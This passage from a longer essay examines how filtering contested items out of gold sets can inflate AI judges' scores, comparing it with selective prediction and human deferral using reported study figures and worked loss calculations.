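Dropping unstable verdicts can also create an apparent consensus among judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept a judge's verdict only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

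They found what they call a hidden consensus. Even when two judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. This figure leaves out two judges with severe position bias, and it covers only 22 per cent of the possible comparisons, because both judges had to give a stable reading. An appendix reports what happens under other rules:

| Rule | Agreement on overall preference | Agreement on attributes |
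|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, unstable readings removed | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Raw agreement, first reading only | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Kappa, with "no stable direction" as a third category | 0.491 | 0.425 |
| Kappa, first reading only, with "no direction" as a third category | 0.491 | 0.431 |

Attributes lead by 13.6 points in the first row and trail in the last two. The kappa rows both restore the abstentions as a category and correct for chance. The second row shows the filter's effect more clearly, because it uses the same measure as the first but keeps the readings that changed with the order. The lead disappears there, so filtering for stability accounts for all of the attributes' advantage in raw agreement.

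It is harder to explain why attributes then fall behind, because Cao and colleagues do not report a kappa for the resolved comparisons alone. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that judges chose each side of a pair equally often. Kappa would then equal twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.81 for attributes and 0.54 for preferences. On this estimate, attributes stay well ahead after the correction for chance, and the third category is responsible for the reversal. The estimate fails if judges mostly favoured one side, but the gap would close only if they favoured the same side in about 89 per cent of the resolved attribute comparisons. The switch from raw agreement to kappa therefore probably explains little of the reversal.

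The published averages also let us estimate how often two judges' first readings agreed on the attribute comparisons that the stability filter later discarded. They agreed on about 56 per cent of these when the judges had chosen different winners and about 60 per cent when they had chosen the same winner. Coin flips would agree on 50 per cent. On the comparisons the filter kept, agreement was 86 and 92 per cent respectively.

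These figures measure agreement between judges, which does not guarantee accuracy. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the test was uneven, because judges stated their overall preference only once, so none could be discarded as unstable. Even so, when a judge is inconsistent on an item, other judges predict its answer little better than chance.

### Items that divide the panel

Consensus filtering removes items because people disagree on them, so the more direct question is whether evaluators err more on those items. Simply comparing scores on agreed and contested items exaggerates any difference in error rates, because the answer key is less reliable on contested items. For instance, if two people give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, any evaluator matches exactly one of them.

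One way around this is to collect many more labels. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset built by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from existing tests of everyday inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The best language models of the time were almost perfect on items with high human agreement but barely beat random guessing on items with low agreement. Most of the errors that the models shared were on low-agreement items.

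When opinion in the population splits 60 to 40, the more popular answer wins a majority of five labels about 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 100 labels about 97 per cent of the time. With 100 labels, noise in the answer key is therefore less likely to explain ChaosNLI's result than it would be to explain a similar result on an ordinary gold set. But the models were classifiers from 2020 that answered the questions themselves, and today's judges may behave differently.

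In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how often an annotator would give a different label on a second try, removed that inconsistency as noise, and compared a classifier's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier of toxic comments scored 0.95 against the usual single answer key but 0.73 against individual opinions. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because a single prediction cannot match two opposite opinions, but the conventional score did not show how many people would disagree with the classifier.

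*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) finds the same concentration with AI annotators. The three researchers repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. They and 13 language models labelled every text from the same written instructions, and the researchers worked separately, without discussing hard cases. The models disagreed with the humans more on texts that divided the humans, partly because of the arithmetic described above. But the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts, and that comparison uses no human labels. When the researchers clarified an underspecified set of instructions, agreement improved both among humans and between humans and models, so some of the contested texts had evidently been hard because the instructions were vague.

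For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people and two AI judges marked answers. The people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27 per cent of the cases where the judges disagreed. That is 8.4 times the rate in cases where the judges agreed, which works out at about 3 per cent.

In the other 73 per cent of cases that split the judges, the two people agreed, so one of the judges must have contradicted them. Human disagreement is a strong sign of trouble for a judge, but a filter that removed the cases where the humans disagreed would have kept most of the cases that split these judges.

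The link can also be weak. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) scored answers from search-based chatbots by how many relevant facts each contained, using GPT-4.1 to extract and check the facts. The score favoured the answer that the human user had rejected on 19 per cent of ambiguous queries and 14 per cent of reasoning-heavy ones. With 196 and 288 queries in the two groups, that 5-point gap could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 also decided which queries were ambiguous, and each pair of answers had only one human vote, so the study tests a looser idea than disagreement within a panel.

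### Physicians who abstain and models that answer

A German medical benchmark contains both kinds of omission and lets the evaluators abstain openly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill a gap in each of 3,800 exam-style statements. Ten physicians and nine AI judges marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. The physicians also rated each question's difficulty.

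Panel disagreement excluded very few answers. All ten physicians rated 200 core questions, and two rated each of the other 3,600. Of the 18,000 answers to those 3,600 questions, 2,770, or about 15 per cent, had no majority after the first two ratings. The tenth physician then rated them, which left only 353 answers, or 2 per cent, without a key. Requiring the first two raters to agree would have required fewer ratings but excluded the full 15 per cent, about the same share as LSR-Ben excluded.

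Many of the rescued keys were decided by two votes to one, so they would be well suited to testing premise 3. But the judges' published agreement scores cover only the 200 core questions, so they do not measure how the judges did on the answers that initially divided the physicians.

The abstentions show a clearer pattern. The table gives the share of answers on which each evaluator abstained, by the difficulty that the physicians assigned to the question:

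| Evaluator | Easiest | Second tier | Third tier | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 7.5% |

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The two judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained, and the two that abstained most were the least accurate of the nine and hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones. The difficulty ratings are rough, since the physicians agreed poorly on them. The table shows how often each evaluator gave no verdict, but a low rate does not prove that a judge was wrong where a physician would have declined. Philipp and colleagues call for further tests of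 whether judges abstain on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

The agreement scores exclude abstentions, which favours the physicians in the comparison with judges. On average, a physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine on 88.3 per cent of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus of all ten on 87.8 per cent. But the physicians' figure covers only answers they felt able to judge, while Gemini 3 Flash judged every answer. If physicians abstained on 5 per cent of the core answers and would have matched the consensus on half of those, their agreement over all answers would be about 86.4 per cent, slightly below the judge's.

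A physician's abstention also poorly predicts which questions will be hard for a model. Going by the author list, eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, but the questions came from flashcards for a general medical examination. Several of them might be unable to answer a question about skin disease that is easy for a model trained on dermatology textbooks.

### Errors on items that people settle

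Judges also make many mistakes that have little to do with human disagreement, including on items that few human panels would split over. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded chatbot answers by rewording the items of a list and repeating them. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. In a separate test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on elementary problems that it could solve when asked directly. When it first worked out its own solution to use as a reference, it failed in only 3 trials.

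Newer judges have subtler versions of the problem. In *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges rejected about 5 per cent of the answers that people had marked as correct, but 25 to 29 per cent of valid answers that differed from the expected one. The judges apparently relied too heavily on the reference answer. People may also have disagreed about some of these alternatives, but a panel that recognises them as valid will keep them in the gold set, where rejecting them lowers the judge's score.

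Philipp and colleagues found that four of the five judges that also supplied answers rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families rated the same answers. This error depends on which model wrote the answer, and filtering by human agreement does nothing to remove it.

Judges can also fail on most of the items that people agree on. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how chatbots respond when a user disputes what they have said. An AI judge sorted the replies, and two people labelled a sample. Where the two people agreed, the judge matched them 84 to 96 per cent of the time on most questions. On a question with four options for what became of the chatbot's original claim, it matched them only 44.9 per cent of the time. Reducing the options to two, kept or dropped, raised the figure to 85.2 per cent. The two people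 also had trouble with the four options (their kappa was only 0.54), so the items people agree on can still include hard ones.

A panel can even be close to unanimous throughout. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 responses, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967, so a consensus filter would have removed almost nothing. The paper concludes that variation among the annotators is unlikely to be the main reason for any substantial gap between its two AI judges and the human ratings.

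Li and colleagues planted errors in good answers, so they knew which answer was better without human labels. On their hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7 per cent, but it caught only 59.2 per cent of the cases in which the worse answer left out a necessary qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5 per cent overall but did 11.3 points better than Sonnet on these omissions. A whole human panel might also overlook a missing qualification, and the item would then stay in the gold set with a useless or wrong key.

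### Agreement on wrong answers and judges that outdo the panel

Judges can agree on the wrong winner. In Cao and colleagues' data, two judges chose the same winner about 76 per cent of the time, excluding pairs of answers whose reference label was a tie. In roughly a quarter of those agreements, both judges contradicted the reference label. Not every contradiction was an error, because some of the labels record one person's taste.

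Human labellers can also share mistakes, and a strong evaluator can then lose marks for being right. When a labeller on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. This shows that many of the original votes were not firmly held, but not necessarily that they were wrong, since a fluent argument may have persuaded some labellers to accept a worse answer. Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence when a careful human and a capable model disagree.

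The reason a panel splits affects whether filtering makes a judge's score too high or too low. If the problem is beyond most of the panel, as may have happened with the discarded ProcessBench solutions, a judge that can solve it may do no worse on the dropped items than on the retained ones. If the panel also agrees on wrong answers for many of the retained items, the judge could do better on the dropped items, and the filtered score would be too low. To find out, testers need answers that do not depend on the panel, such as a formally checked proof or the result of a later medical test.

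### Whether the filter removes exactly the hardest cases

Premise 3 is plausible for most gold sets, but the claim that filtering removes exactly the hardest cases is too strong. Filtering comes closest to this when it drops items on which the judge reverses its verdict after the answers are swapped, because the judge is right in only one of the two orders. Dropping items that divided a panel removes items that are harder than average for most evaluators, but also some that are merely vague, close or outside the panel's expertise.

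Most of a judge's errors can remain in the gold set even when the judge errs far more often on the items a filter drops. If a filter drops 15 of 100 items, and a judge errs on 30 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, the dropped items account for 4.5 expected errors and the gold set for 8.5. The judge would score 90 per cent on the gold set and 87 per cent on all 100 items. If it erred on 60 per cent of the dropped items instead, they would account for about half its errors, and its full score would be 82.5 per cent. Filtering hides the most from users when a judge's errors are concentrated in the dropped items.

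## How selective prediction counts and charges abstentions

A filtered score is misleading when errors are concentrated in the omitted items. In selective prediction that concentration is the goal, because a system that may decline to answer does best when it declines exactly the items it would have got wrong. Researchers have studied such systems for more than sixty years and have several ways of reporting how much a system leaves unanswered, which differ in how much they penalize it for abstaining.

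### Chow's rule

The basic rule goes back to Chi-Keung Chow, who worked on character recognition and asked, in papers of 1957 and 1970, when a machine should refuse to classify a character. Suppose that a right verdict costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. Let d now stand for the abstention cost, which is the loss for each item without a verdict. If the evaluator's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs d. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the rule is

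abstain if p < 1 − d

At d = 0.1, the evaluator should answer only when its best answer is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. At d = 0.3, 70 per cent is enough. The best answer to a yes-or-no question is always at least 50 per cent likely to be right, so abstaining never helps once d reaches 0.5. With more possible answers, abstaining can help at higher values of d. For example, an evaluator that must find the first error in a ten-step solution chooses among eleven answers. The best of them can have a probability as low as 1 in 11, so abstaining can help until d reaches about 0.91.

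If abstention is free, the rule tells the evaluator to decline every item on which it is less than certain.

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose an evaluator puts its chance of being right at 95 per cent for each item in a group but is right on only 75 per cent of them. At d = 0.1 it will answer them all, with an average penalty of 0.25 per item, when the penalty for abstaining would have been 0.1. The rule also assigns the same penalty to every error. If passing a flawed proof does more harm than failing a sound one, the confidence threshold should be higher for passing a proof than for failing one.

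### Two evaluators and the price of an abstention

Coverage is the share of items on which an evaluator that may abstain gives a verdict, and selective risk is its error rate on those items. Together with d they give the average loss per item:

average loss = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × d

Take two evaluators, each with 1,000 items to judge:

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
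| Coverage | 60% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 12% |
| Wrong verdicts | 30 | 108 |
| Abstentions | 400 | 100 |
| Average loss | 0.03 + 0.4d | 0.108 + 0.1d |

B makes 78 more errors than A and abstains 300 fewer times, so its average loss is lower than A's when the penalty per abstention, d, exceeds 78/300, or 0.26. At d = 0.1, A's average loss is 0.07 and B's is 0.118. At d = 0.5, A's is 0.23 and B's is 0.158. A leaderboard that listed only selective risk would rank A first regardless of the value of d.

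A third option is to refuse every item, which incurs a penalty of d per item. This beats A whenever d is below A's error rate of 0.05. So if abstention carried no penalty, the best evaluator would be one that never gives a verdict.

The penalty for an abstention, d, depends on what happens afterward. Suppose an expert then spends ten minutes on the item and always gets it right, while a wrong verdict takes an hour to repair. Then d is 10/60, or about 0.17, and A is the better choice. If the repair takes only twenty minutes, d is 0.5 and B is better. Two users with different repair times can therefore both be right to rank the same evaluators differently.

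### Targets in place of prices

Many users cannot put a number on d, the cost of abstaining. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) illustrate the difficulty with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead use the trade-off between the error rate on answered items and the share of items answered, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analysed in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

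A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off. Testers sort the items by the evaluator's confidence and admit them one at a time, starting with those it is most confident about. After each item, they plot the error rate among the admitted items against the share admitted. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, the curve starts low and rises to the evaluator's overall error rate when every item has been admitted. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is roughly flat.

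*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for a user to pick a point on the curve. The user can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the risk cap with Chow's approach, which needs an explicit cost.

Geifman and El-Yaniv cap the error rate on the images a classifier accepts. Their method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and searches for the confidence threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the true error rate under the cap with high probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a network that classified 93.5 per cent of them correctly. They allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance that the true error rate would exceed the cap. The first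 three columns below show their results on fresh images. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the error rate on the additional images accepted under each looser cap.

| Cap on error rate | Coverage | Error rate on answered images | Error rate on images added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
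| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

The last column shows that choosing a cap implies a penalty for abstaining. A user who chooses 3 per cent accepts a group of images on which the network errs 22 per cent of the time and rejects a group on which it errs 34 per cent of the time. By Chow's rule, that choice makes sense if d is between 0.22 and 0.34. A user who chooses 1 per cent treats an abstention as less than a tenth as bad as an error. The 50 per cent in the bottom row is a rough estimate because it is based on fewer than a hundred added images.

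The error rate depends on which items the selector accepts as well as on coverage. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence measures for the same network at 60 per cent coverage. One was the network's highest output score, and the other was how much the output varied when they switched off random parts of the network. The error rate was about 10 per cent with the output score and more than 20 per cent with the other measure.

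### The area under the curve

Most researchers who compare many systems summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which equals the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

A test with ten items and a single error shows why. If the error is on the item with the highest confidence, selective risk is 100 per cent when the evaluator answers one item, 50 per cent when it answers two, and 10 per cent when it answers all ten. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors so far by the total number of items at every step, rather than by the number answered. They call the result the generalised risk. It equals coverage times selective risk, which is the first term of the average loss.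 The table gives both averages for different positions of the error.

| Position of the error in the confidence order | Average selective risk | Average generalised risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving the error from first to second place lowers the average selective risk by 0.1, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 0.01. The average generalised risk falls by 0.01 for each place the error moves down.

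Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10 and found that one was more accurate and better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, yet had the worse area under the standard curve. Four confident errors, out of 446 errors in all, caused much of the difference. Both systems made their most confident errors on pictures that were highly ambiguous or mislabelled. This supports consensus filtering, because a few bad labels can substantially change the standard measure, and a panel that dropped disputed pictures would probably have caught some of them.

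When they ranked thirteen confidence measures on six datasets, switching to the new area changed the top three on five of the six. The new area also has a simple formula. Let a be accuracy, and let q be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

area = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

An evaluator with 80 per cent accuracy scores 0.02 if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly and 0.10 if its confidence is uninformative (lower is better). An evaluator with 90 per cent accuracy and uninformative confidence scores 0.05, so the less accurate evaluator scores better if its q is above about 0.81.

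The summaries charge for different things:

| Summary | Charge for a wrong verdict | Charge for an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at one coverage | One error among the verdicts given | None |
| Generalised risk at one coverage | One error among all items | None |
| Coverage under a risk cap | None until the cap | Lowers the result |
| Area under the selective-risk curve | Heavy if confidence was high | None, but the average includes full coverage |
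| Area under the generalised-risk curve | Rises evenly with confidence | None, but the average includes full coverage |
| Average loss | 1 | d |
| Accuracy with abstentions counted as misses | 1 | 1 |

Neither area penalizes abstention directly. Both limit what an evaluator can gain by abstaining, because they average over every coverage level, including full coverage, where it must answer every item. To compute either area, testers need an answer key and a forced answer for every item. Both areas also give performance at 10 per cent coverage as much weight as performance at 90 per cent, although few users would want an evaluator that answers one item in ten. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over a narrower range when a user knows which coverage levels are irrelevant.

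A filtered score belongs in the top row of the table, but papers on selective prediction normally print the coverage next to the risk.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) apply these ideas in *Trust or Escalate* to AI judges that choose the better of two texts. They aim to build a system that agrees with people at a rate the user sets in advance and abstains when it cannot meet that rate.

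The system by Jung and colleagues first estimates the judge's confidence. It shows the judge up to five past decisions by one human annotator and asks it to predict that person's verdict on a new pair. It repeats this for up to five annotators and averages the predicted probabilities. The confidence is the average for the more likely verdict. It falls when the simulated annotators disagree, so the method in effect simulates a panel and can run on any new item.

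For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 points, with the judge's own output probability, to 9.5. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' decisions with coin flips, the gap was 11.3 points. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, the gap was 19.6 points with the output probability, 3.9 with the method and 7.9 with coin flips. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking the judge several times with different examples, and a smaller part from using people's real preferences.

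The researchers then set the threshold using about 500 calibration pairs with human labels. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs it would answer, and compute an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. They stop before this limit exceeds the rate the user allows. For example, suppose the user allows 10 per cent disagreement and a 10 per cent chance that the guarantee fails. If a single judge would answer 100 of the calibration pairs, five disagreements are acceptable, but six are too many. The margin below 10 allows for luck in the choice of calibration pairs.

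When a judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the system passes the pair to a stronger judge. In the main tests the order was Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each later judge has its own threshold, which the researchers set on the calibration pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains.

On TL;DR, with a target of 90 per cent agreement, Jung and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on different random splits of the data:

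| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with a calibrated threshold but no safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full system | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment kept coverage high but missed the target in more than half of the runs. The full system met the target in about 90 per cent of runs, consistent with the allowed 10 per cent failure rate, but left 44 per cent of the pairs without a verdict. On ChatArena, a sample of about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the full system reached more than 80 per cent agreement while covering 79.1 per cent of the pairs. The two cheaper judges gave 88.1 per cent of those verdicts.

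Whether this beats plain GPT-4 depends on d. In one comparison on ChatArena, GPT-4 answered everything and agreed with people 77.8 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.222 if every disagreement counts as an error. A version of the system with one simulated annotator per judge covered 77.6 per cent of pairs and agreed with people on 80.2 per cent of those, for a loss of 0.154 + 0.224d. The two losses are equal when d is about 0.31. Above that value, a user who cares only about verdicts is better off letting GPT-4 answer everything, though the system cost about a fifth as much to run.

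The guarantee sets a minimum for average agreement on only the items that the system judges. Because the minimum applies to the average, the permitted errors can all fall in one kind of item. If the system judges 600 pairs at a 90 per cent target, it may get 60 wrong, and all 60 could be comparisons of legal advice.

The proof also assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs being judged. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from another. The system still met its targets in more than 90 per cent of runs. Coverage at an 85 per cent target was 55.4 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent in the ordinary test. When the target was raised to 90 per cent, coverage with the different chatbots fell to 31.8 per cent.

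Jung and colleagues also checked whether the system declines the items that divide people. They collected three to five human labels for each of 600 ChatArena pairs. On average, 90.2 per cent of the labels matched the majority on pairs that the system judged, and 81.5 per cent on pairs that it declined. The difference is statistically clear, but people agreed fairly well even on the declined pairs, so a consensus filter would have removed a different set. In one TL;DR example, Mistral-7B sided with the majority on a pair of summaries that had split the annotators 60 to 40.

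### Abstaining judges and filtered test sets

Even when an evaluator abstains openly, its score can leave out items that the testers filtered out beforehand. Jung and colleagues compared confidence measures only on pairs without ties. The main ChatArena test appears to have the same limit, because its prompt lets the judge choose only one answer or the other, and Jung and colleagues note that Auto-J, a third dataset, has a tie label "unlike the other two datasets".

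According to *TODO* (2024), a paper about training language models on preference data with ties, ties make up 29.4 per cent of a public dataset of conversations from Chatbot Arena, the source of the ChatArena pairs. If the ChatArena sample came from votes with that share of ties, covering 79.1 per cent of the untied pairs would mean covering only about 56 per cent of all pairs. The guarantee would also apply only to pairs on which a person had picked a winner, and a user cannot know in advance which pairs those will be.

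Results on Auto-J suggest that ties make a large difference. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on only 63.2 per cent of the dataset's pairs, and Jung and colleagues say the tie label may be why. With a target of 80 per cent agreement, their system covered 42.6 per cent of Auto-J, little more than half its coverage on ChatArena at the same target. The datasets differ in other ways too, so ties may not account for the whole gap.

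*DIAL* (2026), which combines AI verdicts with human labels and corrects for position bias, also leaves out ties. Of its 7,738 Chatbot Arena records, people called 814 a tie and marked 1,494 as "both bad", so the analysis uses 5,430, or about 70 per cent. It drops the AI judges' own ties too, 6.6 per cent of their verdicts. As a check, the researchers counted ties as half a win for each side and reached the same qualitative conclusions. This supports the ranking of chatbots, which is what they wanted to estimate, but it is weaker evidence about how a judge behaves on a pair of equally bad answers. A judge that confidently prefers one of them has made a mistake that counting half a win for each side does not capture.

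### A judge that looks things up before it abstains

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, more evidence can turn an abstention into a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this idea to judging answers to factual questions. The judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and judges again using the results. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a permitted error rate of 20 per cent, about 45 per cent of items from the quiz benchmark TriviaQA needed no search. Badshah and colleagues report that the two-stage judge kept to its target error rates and gave verdicts on substantially more items than a judge with only one of the stages.

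Badshah and colleagues guarantee a cap on the error rate among accepted verdicts, at a confidence level the user chooses. The proof holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But the method tries many pairs on the calibration data and keeps the one with the highest coverage, and that pair's low error rate may be partly luck. They therefore add a stricter version that divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of pairs tried. With 100 candidates for each threshold there are 10,000 pairs, so a 5 per cent chance becomes 0.0005 per cent for each pair. This restores the guarantee for the chosen pair, but it requires a stricter threshold and leads to more abstentions. Jung and colleagues avoid that division by testing thresholds in a fixed order.

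The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the keys. Badshah and colleagues derive them by comparing each answer with a reference answer, using exact matching, word overlap or another language model. A correct answer in unusual words can therefore receive the wrong key, in which case the cap limits disagreement with the key rather than actual error.

When the judge remains unsure, the method "flags the instance for human review". According to a footnote, nobody does this review, and the items are dropped from the automated evaluation. Coverage shows how many items are dropped, but the experiment doesn't account for the cost of human review or the errors reviewers might make.

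### Selectors that predict human disagreement

Some selectors are designed to imitate a panel of annotators at the time of use. In an early example, *Exploiting 'Subjective' Annotations* (2008), Dennis Reidsma and Rieks op den Akker trained separate classifiers on different annotators' labels and gave a verdict only when the classifiers agreed. Such a system needs human labels for training but not for new items.

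Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) develop the idea in *Crowd-Calibrator*, which uses two models. The first is an ordinary classifier, trained on majority labels, that gives a probability for each label. The second estimates how a crowd of people would divide over the same item. The system abstains if the two sets of probabilities are far apart. For instance, it abstains if the classifier gives a 95 per cent probability that a post is hateful but the second model predicts an even split.

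If the system uses distance alone, it answers when the classifier and the crowd are both evenly split, because the two match perfectly. It does so even though nobody could say which answer is right. Khurana and colleagues therefore tested a version that adds a penalty for the classifier's own uncertainty.

Estimating how a crowd would label each item is the hard part. For everyday inference, the researchers could use ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item. Ordinary hate-speech datasets have only one to five labels per post, so they trained a separate model for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 posts, and combined the models' predictions.

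On 312 test items from ChaosNLI, a selector that used only the classifier's confidence reached 90 per cent accuracy on 8.5 per cent of the items, while the best version of Crowd-Calibrator reached it on 36 per cent. On the main hate-speech test, coverage at 90 per cent accuracy was about equal, at 69.3 per cent for the confidence-only selector and at most 69.8 per cent for Crowd-Calibrator. Crowd-Calibrator did better on hate-speech datasets that the classifier had not seen in training, though the best choice of annotators varied between datasets. The uncertainty penalty helped on ChaosNLI but hurt on another inference dataset.

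This is about as close as a working selector has come to consensus filtering, and the results depended heavily on the labels. Predicted disagreement was a much better signal than the classifier's confidence when there were 100 opinions per item to learn from, but it added almost nothing on familiar data when there were only a few dozen annotators.

### Consensus filtering compared with open abstention

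The two practices differ on each point that determines what a score is worth to a user:

| | Selective prediction | Consensus filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The evaluator, usually through its confidence | The panel, before any evaluator has seen the item |
| Can the rule run at the time of use? | Yes, on each new item | Only with a new panel for each item |
| Does the report give the share left out? | Usually, as coverage | Sometimes, as a retention rate |
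| What happens to such items in use? | They get no verdict or go to another decider | The evaluator judges them like any others |
| Who pays? | The user pays d for each abstention | The user pays for each wrong verdict and gets no warning |

Coverage and retention rate are both shares of items, but only coverage helps predict how often a deployed evaluator will abstain. If new items resemble the test items, someone who deploys an evaluator with 80 per cent coverage can expect to handle about one item in five some other way. An evaluator tested on a gold set with 80 per cent retention may still answer every item it receives. When an evaluator may abstain and its gold set has also lost its contested items, readers need both figures. Coverage of 90 per cent on a gold set that kept 70 per cent of its items means that the evaluator gave scored verdicts on 63 per cent of the original collection.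 The two figures don't show whether it would have abstained on the contested items, where good selection matters most.

The last row of the table shows that calling a dropped item an uncharged abstention sometimes understates the problem. The evaluator discussed earlier is right on 56 of 70 retained items and 15 of 30 dropped ones, so its filtered error rate is 20 per cent. If it could recognise the 30 contested items and decline them, a user with d = 0.26 would lose 14 for the wrong verdicts and 7.8 for the abstentions, or 21.8 per 100 items. But the evaluator answers them all, so the user loses 29. The contested items account for 15 of that loss, compared with 7.8 under open abstention and nothing in the filtered score.

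Adding a charge of d for every dropped item would therefore correct the score only if the evaluator's error rate on those items equaled d. If the error rate is higher, the charge is too low, and an evaluator that handles contested items well would be charged for abstentions it never made. Instead of guessing, testers can run the evaluator on the contested items, allow it to abstain, and record how often it does. They need answer keys only to score the verdicts it gives.

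## What deferring contested cases to humans costs

The abstention cost d stands for whatever happens to an item after an evaluator declines it, and often a person then has to decide. Deferral is an abstention that passes the item to another decider, usually a human, whose errors and time also count. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that since somebody must often rule on every case in the end, developers should train and score the evaluator and the human as one system. Its average loss per item is

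average loss = share kept × evaluator's error rate + share deferred × (human error rate on the deferred items + cost of human time)

The cost of time is measured per deferred item, on the scale where a wrong verdict counts as 1. The bracketed expression replaces d. In the earlier example of an expert who spends ten minutes on an item and is always right, d was about 0.17. If the same expert gets 20 per cent of the deferred items wrong, d rises to about 0.37. This reverses the choice between the two evaluators in that example, because their losses are equal when d is 0.26.

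### Where the human is better

Chow's rule uses one value of d for every item, which is correct only if the human does equally well on all of them. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and does poorly on unpigmented tumours. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system does better if the model decides them.

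Let p be the probability that the evaluator's best answer is right, h the probability that the human gets this particular item wrong, and t the cost of the human's time. The best rule is then

defer if 1 − p > h + t

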